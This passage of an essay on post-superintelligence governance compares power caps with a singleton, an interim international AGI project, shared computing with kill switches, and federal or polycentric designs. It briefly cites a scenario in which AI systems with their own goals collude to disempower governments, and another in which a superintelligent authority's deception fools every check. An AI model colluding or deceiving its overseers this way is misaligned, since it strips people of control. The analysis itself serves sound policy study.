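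Relying on one system can also leave no one able to notice its mistakes. In another example, young radiologists learn from an AI's markings while older ones lose practice, and eventually both miss what the AI misses. With several authorities, one might still have people or machines that could spot the mistake.

How much plurality helps depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each of three independent systems has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. If any system that notices the danger can warn the others, it goes unnoticed only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single system. But if one system's mistake can destroy everyone, three systems are worse than one, because the chance that at least one of them fails is about 27%. Plurality therefore protects better against a mistaken policy than against an engineered disease.

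The systems must also differ from one another. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects rival armies to depend on AI systems trained in broadly similar ways. If both sides' systems had goals of their own, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. Suppose three systems each have a 10% chance of failure, and half of that chance comes from a flaw they all share. The chance that all three fail together is then about 5%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if their failures were independent. A cap on shares of power does not make AI systems more different.

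In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could hold a superintelligent authority to account even if its powers were limited. The paper applies six tests, covering legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the authority, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. It finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix the failures of scope and resilience. The other two are harder to fix: citizens may be unable to understand the reasons for decisions, and they would live permanently under a power they could not effectively challenge.

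That second problem exists even if the authority is benevolent. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life arbitrarily, whether or not they ever do. A person who cares only about results may not mind a kind, permanent ruler, but someone who accepts Pettit's definition would object even if the ruler never made a mistake.

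Rost also finds that checks which work independently in ordinary governments would weaken together, because they all depend on people understanding what the authority is doing. Courts, legislatures and auditors provide much less protection if the same deception can fool all of them. Limits on a shared authority would have to withstand this problem, as well as the danger of war while a singleton is forming.

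### How likely control by a few people is

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

By nonplus's estimate, heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's government could see the danger and stop it. These figures are personal judgements, partly combined through a simple model, and nonplus gives wide ranges around them.

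The estimate measures how likely such control is, not how badly it would turn out. If 10% of these outcomes would be terrible, the estimate implies about a 2% chance of a terrible one, rising to about 12% if half of them would be.

A cap on power might not prevent a few people from controlling the future. Under a 40% cap, three dictators could each hold a third of all power and together control the future. A 4% cap would guarantee at least 25 separate rulers, but it would bring back the dangers of having many independent powers.

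### Comparing a bad singleton with a capped world

The following comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a singleton has a one-time 20% chance of going permanently bad and no risk after that. A capped world has a constant 0.1% chance per year of a permanent catastrophe. The capped world's total risk after *T* years is 1 − 0.999^*T*, which reaches 20% when

*T* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.999 ≈ 223

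The capped world is therefore safer over periods shorter than about 223 years, and the singleton over longer ones. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | The capped world's total risk becomes larger after |
|---|---|
| No change | 223 years |
| The singleton's one-time risk is 1% | 10 years |
| The singleton's one-time risk is 10% | 105 years |
| The singleton's one-time risk is 50% | 693 years |
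| The singleton also has a continuing risk of 0.05% a year | 446 years |
| The singleton also has a continuing risk of 0.1% a year | never |
| The capped world's risk halves every 50 years | never |
| The capped world's risk halves every 50 years, but never goes below 0.001% | about 15,500 years |
| The capped world's risk falls to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, and so on | about 4,300 years |

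The forum post's estimate of a 1–10% risk of a very bad ruler gives a break-even point of 10 to 105 years. Anyone who accepts that estimate and expects the capped world's risk to stay constant should prefer the singleton fairly soon. But if the capped world's risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves at least every 155 years or so, its total never reaches 20%.

A singleton's continuing risk could come from a coup, a bad successor or a gradual change in its values. If this risk fell over time while the capped world's did not, the singleton would compare better than it does in the table. But the 20% one-time risk may be too low. Adding a 10% chance of a catastrophic war during the singleton's creation raises it to 28% and moves the break-even point to 328 years.

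The timing of a catastrophe also matters. In the example, the singleton goes bad at the start or not at all, while the capped world may have centuries of good life before a catastrophe. If the aim is to maximize the average number of good years, the singleton does better only over periods longer than about 464 years.

All these figures are based on permanent tyranny and extinction being equally bad. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny *v*, and that every catastrophe in the capped world is an extinction. The singleton is then worth 0.8 + 0.2*v* on average. If lives under the tyranny are worth half as much as lives in a good future, *v* is 0.5 and the capped world becomes worse on average than the singleton after 105 years. If the tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, *v* is −1 and this happens after 511 years. If *v* is below −4, the singleton is worse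 on average than certain extinction, so the capped world is better over any period.

A tyranny might also use its power to prevent extinction for a very long time. That is an advantage if life under it is worth living and the tyranny may one day end, but it makes matters worse if the tyranny is permanent and cruel.

Some disasters in a capped world would leave survivors who could rebuild. A war that killed 15% of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation but might not end civilisation permanently. If only one in ten of the capped world's catastrophes were permanent, its yearly risk of a permanent one would be 0.01%, and the break-even point in the original example would move from 223 years to about 2,230.

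## Arrangements that combine caps with common authority

Those break-even dates depend on treating a capped world and a singleton as alternatives, but one arrangement might be both. On Bostrom's definition, even a self-enforcing moral code can be a singleton, so a permanent cap that nobody could break might be one too. A fully effective cap may therefore already provide the coordination that critics of caps want, but if the cap is less than fully effective, actors may still race and attack for fear that somebody will escape it.

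### Whether an enforced cap is already a singleton

Bostrom counts a moral code as a global authority only if it is detailed enough to coordinate world society as a whole. A rule that nobody may hold more than 40% of all power prescribes very little. Three powers could obey it while doubling their arsenals every year, racing one another to claim the stars, and leaving small laboratories free to make dangerous diseases.

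The body that enforces a cap matters more than the cap's wording. If the cap also binds the enforcer, the enforcer can't be stronger than an actor at the ceiling, so it needs help from other members. Under a ceiling of 40% of total power, the others start with at least 60% and can probably restrain one violator. But if three powers hold 40%, 40% and 20%, and the two largest collude, the third can't stop them. An enforcer able to defeat both without help would need more power than the two combined, and so would exceed the ceiling.

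An enforcer exempt from the cap and strong enough to defeat any coalition would be nearly a singleton. Even if its written duties covered only the cap, it could ban a weapon or divide up the asteroids whenever it chose, and it could become a tyranny that nobody could correct. A cap that members enforce on one another reduces that danger but provides less coordination. The first half of the dilemma therefore applies only to some effective caps.

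Remote control of AI chips blurs the difference between a cap and a common authority. A body that could switch off everyone's AI chips could make others obey it even if it owned no weapons. Dividing control of the switch among several holders would keep any one of them from having that power alone.

The other half of the dilemma depends on how sure a state must be that the cap will hold. In the earlier example of preventive war, a declining state kept the peace if it was at least 75% sure. Real governments may want much more assurance. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, recounts that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating on atomic weapons wasn't good enough. A state that refuses those odds must think that being cheated would be at least 99 times as bad as a working agreement would be good. Some governments may well think so about superintelligence.

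### An interim project with shared votes

A joint project to build AGI could combine common authority with limits on each member by dividing control inside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend this in Forethought's note on world government. They want governments to run the project because company boards were not designed to hold political power, and they want several governments involved so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

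These arrangements would weight countries' votes, because with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They would also keep the weights fixed, because AI might let a country multiply its population very quickly, with digital citizens or children raised by robots, and win control of any body that gave each person a vote.

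MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed weights can end up far out of proportion. The United States Senate, which gives every state two seats, is a mild example. In 1790 the most populous state had about 13 times as many people as the least populous, and by 2020 the ratio had grown to nearly 70.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the details, including a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each country's share of the votes would depend on its investment. The United States would hold 52%, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

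A weakness in the voting rules could let the United States reach a two-thirds majority alone. The other eight founders hold 15% of the shares between them, 10% go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% are for sale to companies and individuals, who get no votes. If they bought all 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of the 77 remaining voting shares, or 67.5%. If the two-thirds rule counted only shares with votes, the only other check on major decisions would be the requirement that the founders agree, which the draft treaty leaves out.

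The plan also has physical checks, which may matter more than the votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models and give each founder a piece, and unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

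Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model. This should reduce racing among them, and if the project had a large lead, it could pause for months at a dangerous stage. The project could also ban particularly dangerous uses of AI.

The risk of war is harder to judge, because countries outside the project might steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack the data centres. The plan offers them cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty if they stop training frontier models. China could join, though not as a founder. But a promise from a project that might soon be able to dominate everyone has the same commitment problem as a promise from a single rising state.

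MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the chance of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, but not that they are best overall. Forethought tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power.

Giving one member 52% of the votes in what might become a world government would be a strange result for anyone who wants a 40% cap. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought models the plan, offers some precedent for reducing such a majority. The United States began with about 61% of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited each member to 40% of the board's votes and divided any excess equally among the others. But controlling a satellite network could not have let the United States rule the world, so it had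 much less to give up than a country with a majority in a superintelligence project would.

### A shared computing body that its members can stop

Multi-sovereign deterrence is a proposal to give a common body a great deal of power while its members keep the means to disable it. It builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff in which rivals sabotage any bid for dominance. States would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored sites under an international organisation. The organisation would develop AI for its members, monitor how they used it and restrict access for those who broke the rules. The organisation itself could use advanced AI for only a few purposes, such as making AI safe and strengthening defences.

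Members could stop the organisation in two ways. A minority, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers. If that failed, a state could attack the sites, which would be in remote places to limit deaths.

A low threshold for stopping projects makes sense if missing a dangerous one is much worse than halting a safe one. Suppose ten members judge independently, and each votes to stop a dangerous project 60% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time.

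| Votes needed to stop a project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 99% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 7 of 10 | 38% | 0.001% |

Real members wouldn't judge independently. They might all rely on the same mistaken evidence, or vote to stop a safe project because it would help a rival. Members could also come to depend on the shared computers for hospitals and power supplies, and a minority able to switch the computers off could demand favours by threatening to do so.

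Such a body would not be a full singleton, because its members could destroy it. It would still do more than a cap alone to limit both racing and dangerous technology, since one organisation would know what nearly all the most advanced AI was doing. But the plan depends on dangerous AI continuing to require large computers. If better algorithms let people build it on ordinary hardware, the organisation would have to control far more machines. Even after a shutdown, a state would keep any new weapons it had already designed with the shared AI.

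Getting the plan adopted would be more dangerous than the plan itself. To push the United States and China into joining, European states would warn in advance that they might respond to uncontrolled AI development with trade restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and as a last resort missile strikes on data centres. These warnings might also start the war that the plan is meant to prevent, and even the plan's proponent is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

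### Deudney's union of restrained states

The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers an older alternative to rival states and a world state. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which no authority stands above the members, and hierarchy, in which one authority commands them. He draws on the republican tradition, which treats a tyrant at home and an enemy abroad as two forms of the same danger. In his article *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he calls the structure in between "negarchy", in which the members bind and restrain one another.

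In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) doesn't expect an ordinary world state to form, because states usually formed when one group conquered its neighbours or several united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons have made it easy to destroy a great power but very hard to conquer one, and the Earth has no outside enemy. He therefore sees a growing set of binding mutual restraints as the way out of anarchy. For example, a global agency might hold part of every country's nuclear launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. States would also keep fewer weapons and make them slower to use, giving leaders more time to think in a crisis.

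Deudney's union would try to make missiles slower to launch, which lowers the danger of a surprise attack whatever share each country holds. A cap limits only the shares, so five countries with a fifth of the world's missiles each would satisfy a 20% ceiling even if they could launch every missile within minutes.

His historical case is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, because the states kept their own militias, but the states were not independent enough to count as separate countries. For about thirty years, Congress also kept a balance between the two main blocs, slave states and free states, by admitting them in roughly equal numbers, which gave each side half the Senate. California's admission as a free state in 1850 ended the balance, and the Civil War, which killed at least 620,000 soldiers, began eleven years later.

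The American union kept the peace among its members for more than seventy years, then broke down in civil war, partly because one bloc expected to grow steadily weaker. While it lasted, the balance between the blocs helped to protect slavery, and nearly four million people were enslaved by 1860. Restraints among governments, including a cap, may do nothing for the people those governments oppress.

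Craig objects that an authority without a monopoly of war-making weapons couldn't make a nuclear power obey, and that a clash between the two might end in war or in the authority's collapse. He also expects governments such as Russia's and China's to see Deudney's union as disguised American dominance. He concludes that only a world state could solve the nuclear problem permanently, but that countries would reject one that another country effectively controlled. His own solution is therefore no easier to achieve than Deudney's.

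Present attitudes support the pessimists. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research organisation, Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and nobody can force them to. It finds an aversion even to balanced mutual restraint, which both a cap and a union would require. Deudney once hoped that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock the world into reform, but he now thinks it might lead to more arms races and nuclear attacks.

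Superintelligence could undermine the plan, because members of a union can restrain one another only while none of them can overpower the rest. Nuclear weapons help to preserve that condition by making conquest hard, but one state with a loyal superintelligence might end it. Rendall and colleagues quote an essay by Deudney and Singh (2024), who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". The union would have to prevent any member from gaining sole control of a superintelligence, either by capping power or by forbidding anyone to build one. A union formed after one state had gained such control would depend on that state's consent.

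### Ostrom's many centres of authority

All three designs put one global body or one set of rules at the centre. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) suggests another possibility. It examines how people managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule tied each family's use of the pasture to a number the neighbours could easily count.

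The arrangements that lasted tended to share several features. Users helped make the rules, and the people who checked compliance answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Disputes were cheap to settle, and large systems were made up of smaller ones that had some freedom to run themselves. Ostrom called a system with many such centres of authority "polycentric".

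Applied to AI, this might mean one body to track chips, another to license dangerous biological research and a third to allocate claims in space, each with its own members and powers. A country could quarrel with one body and still cooperate with the others. If one adopted a bad policy, the others might set a better example. Someone who captured one body would not control the rest.

Trivedi and colleagues use Ostrom's work to argue that AI researchers should treat institutions as part of the design of AI systems. They point out that rules keep working only while the people they govern accept them. Participants who consider an arrangement illegitimate resist it, evade it or leave. This is a good reason to give smaller actors a real part in setting a cap, even though the largest could impose one.

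They also write that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws, skills and customs take months or years to follow. The farmers of Törbel had generations to adjust their rules, but a new kind of weapon could appear before separate bodies had agreed which of them was responsible for it.

Ostrom's villages also differed from great powers in that no family could conquer the others, and villagers could turn to courts and governments if needed. Her work is better evidence about monitoring and fairness than about restraining an actor with its own nuclear weapons.

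The table compares the four designs with a cap that has no other authority attached.

| Design | Who decides | What members keep | Racing | War | Dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | Members enforce one rule | Everything below the ceiling | There is less to win, but leaders stay level | Fear of conquest falls if members trust the cap | Little effect |
| Interim AGI project | Weighted votes, with an American majority | Their armies and less advanced AI | Falls among members, may rise outside | May rise with excluded powers | Strong control over the most advanced AI |
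| Multi-sovereign deterrence | A shared body that a minority can halt | Their armies and the means to stop the body | Falls if nearly everyone joins | Lower once in place, higher on the way | Strong while big computers are necessary |
| Deudney's union | States, through binding mutual limits | Most of government, but not full control of nuclear launches | Slower arms races | Falls if great powers comply | Covers only the weapons it names |
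| Many centres of authority | A separate body for each problem | Whatever they haven't handed over | Falls where members can check one another | Little help against a great power | Good for learning, weak if one failure is enough |

Several of these arrangements could include a cap. The interim project could adopt Intelsat's 40% limit on votes, and a union could cap its members' power so that they can still restrain one another. A cap is most effective against domination by one actor, and control of advanced computing against dangerous technology, so omitting either weakens protection against one of these dangers. But each additional power given to the common body also makes it more valuable to whoever captures it.

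### Caps that expire or change

How long a cap should last is a separate question from who enforces it. A permanent cap locks in today's judgement about what to limit. If it limits chips and chips stop mattering, it will restrain the wrong thing, and one actor might take over by other means. A cap that expires lets people correct such a mistake without first agreeing that they made one.

Regular expiry makes a cap much less lasting than it may appear. If a cap lapses every 20 years unless members renew it, it needs 49 renewals to survive for a thousand years. If each renewal is 95% likely, the cap has an 8% chance of lasting that long, and if each is 99% likely, it has a 61% chance. Expiry makes it easier to end a cap that turns out to be a mistake, but it is dangerous if the cap is all that prevents a conquest.

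The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can still leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

An actor near the cap has the most to gain from any exit from it. Before the cap expires, it could train engineers, build factories and stockpile whatever the rule doesn't count. Suppose it holds 40% of all power when the cap ends, and then doubles its power every year while the others take two years to double theirs. It would have a majority after about 14 months and 90% after seven and a half years. Its rivals would foresee this, and by the two-period rule for preventive war, they would attack before the expiry date if they expected its chance of winning a war to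 rise from 40% to 90%. A fixed end date can also make cooperation break down early, as in games with a known last round.

This is probably the best argument for making a cap permanent, but it is weaker against a slow exit. Members could raise the ceiling by one percentage point every ten years, with a right to stop, so going from 40% to 50% would take a century. Rivals can adjust to a slow change much more easily than to a sudden one. They would still need a way to catch an actor that moved faster than the schedule.

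Allowing amendments by a large majority avoids the fixed date, but the size of that majority must be chosen carefully when there are few members. If three powers hold 40%, 40% and 20% and vote according to their power, the two largest can pass anything that needs a two-thirds or even a three-quarters majority. They could abolish the cap and divide the third power's territory. If each power had one vote instead, the two would still have a two-thirds majority. Since no member of a three-power world with a 40% ceiling can hold less than 20%, a weighted threshold above 80% gives each of them a veto. Any one of them could then also block the repair of a flaw that benefited it.

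One compromise is to make the cap itself harder to change than the details of how it is applied. Under the American constitution, three-quarters of the states can ratify most amendments, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. An agreement on caps could similarly require everyone's consent to raise the ceiling but only a majority's to change how inspectors measure power. Actors would then fight over the measurement rules, because a generous way of counting chips can allow an actor as much extra power as a higher ceiling.

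A cap could also last until its members agree on a safer order. The treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of six countries from 1952, was set to last 50 years. When it expired in 2002, the wider European institutions that had grown up around the Community took over its work. The transition was easy and gave no member reason to rearm, because the members had stopped fearing one another long before.

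The interim AGI project would have far less time. Its draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but sets no fallback if the members fail to agree. If the interim rules continued, a member that liked them could delay forever. If they lapsed, the member with the most computing power could wait for the deadline and keep what it had. A stricter fallback, such as halting the project's most advanced systems until members agreed, would give both kinds of member a reason to settle, as long as nobody could keep the systems running alone.
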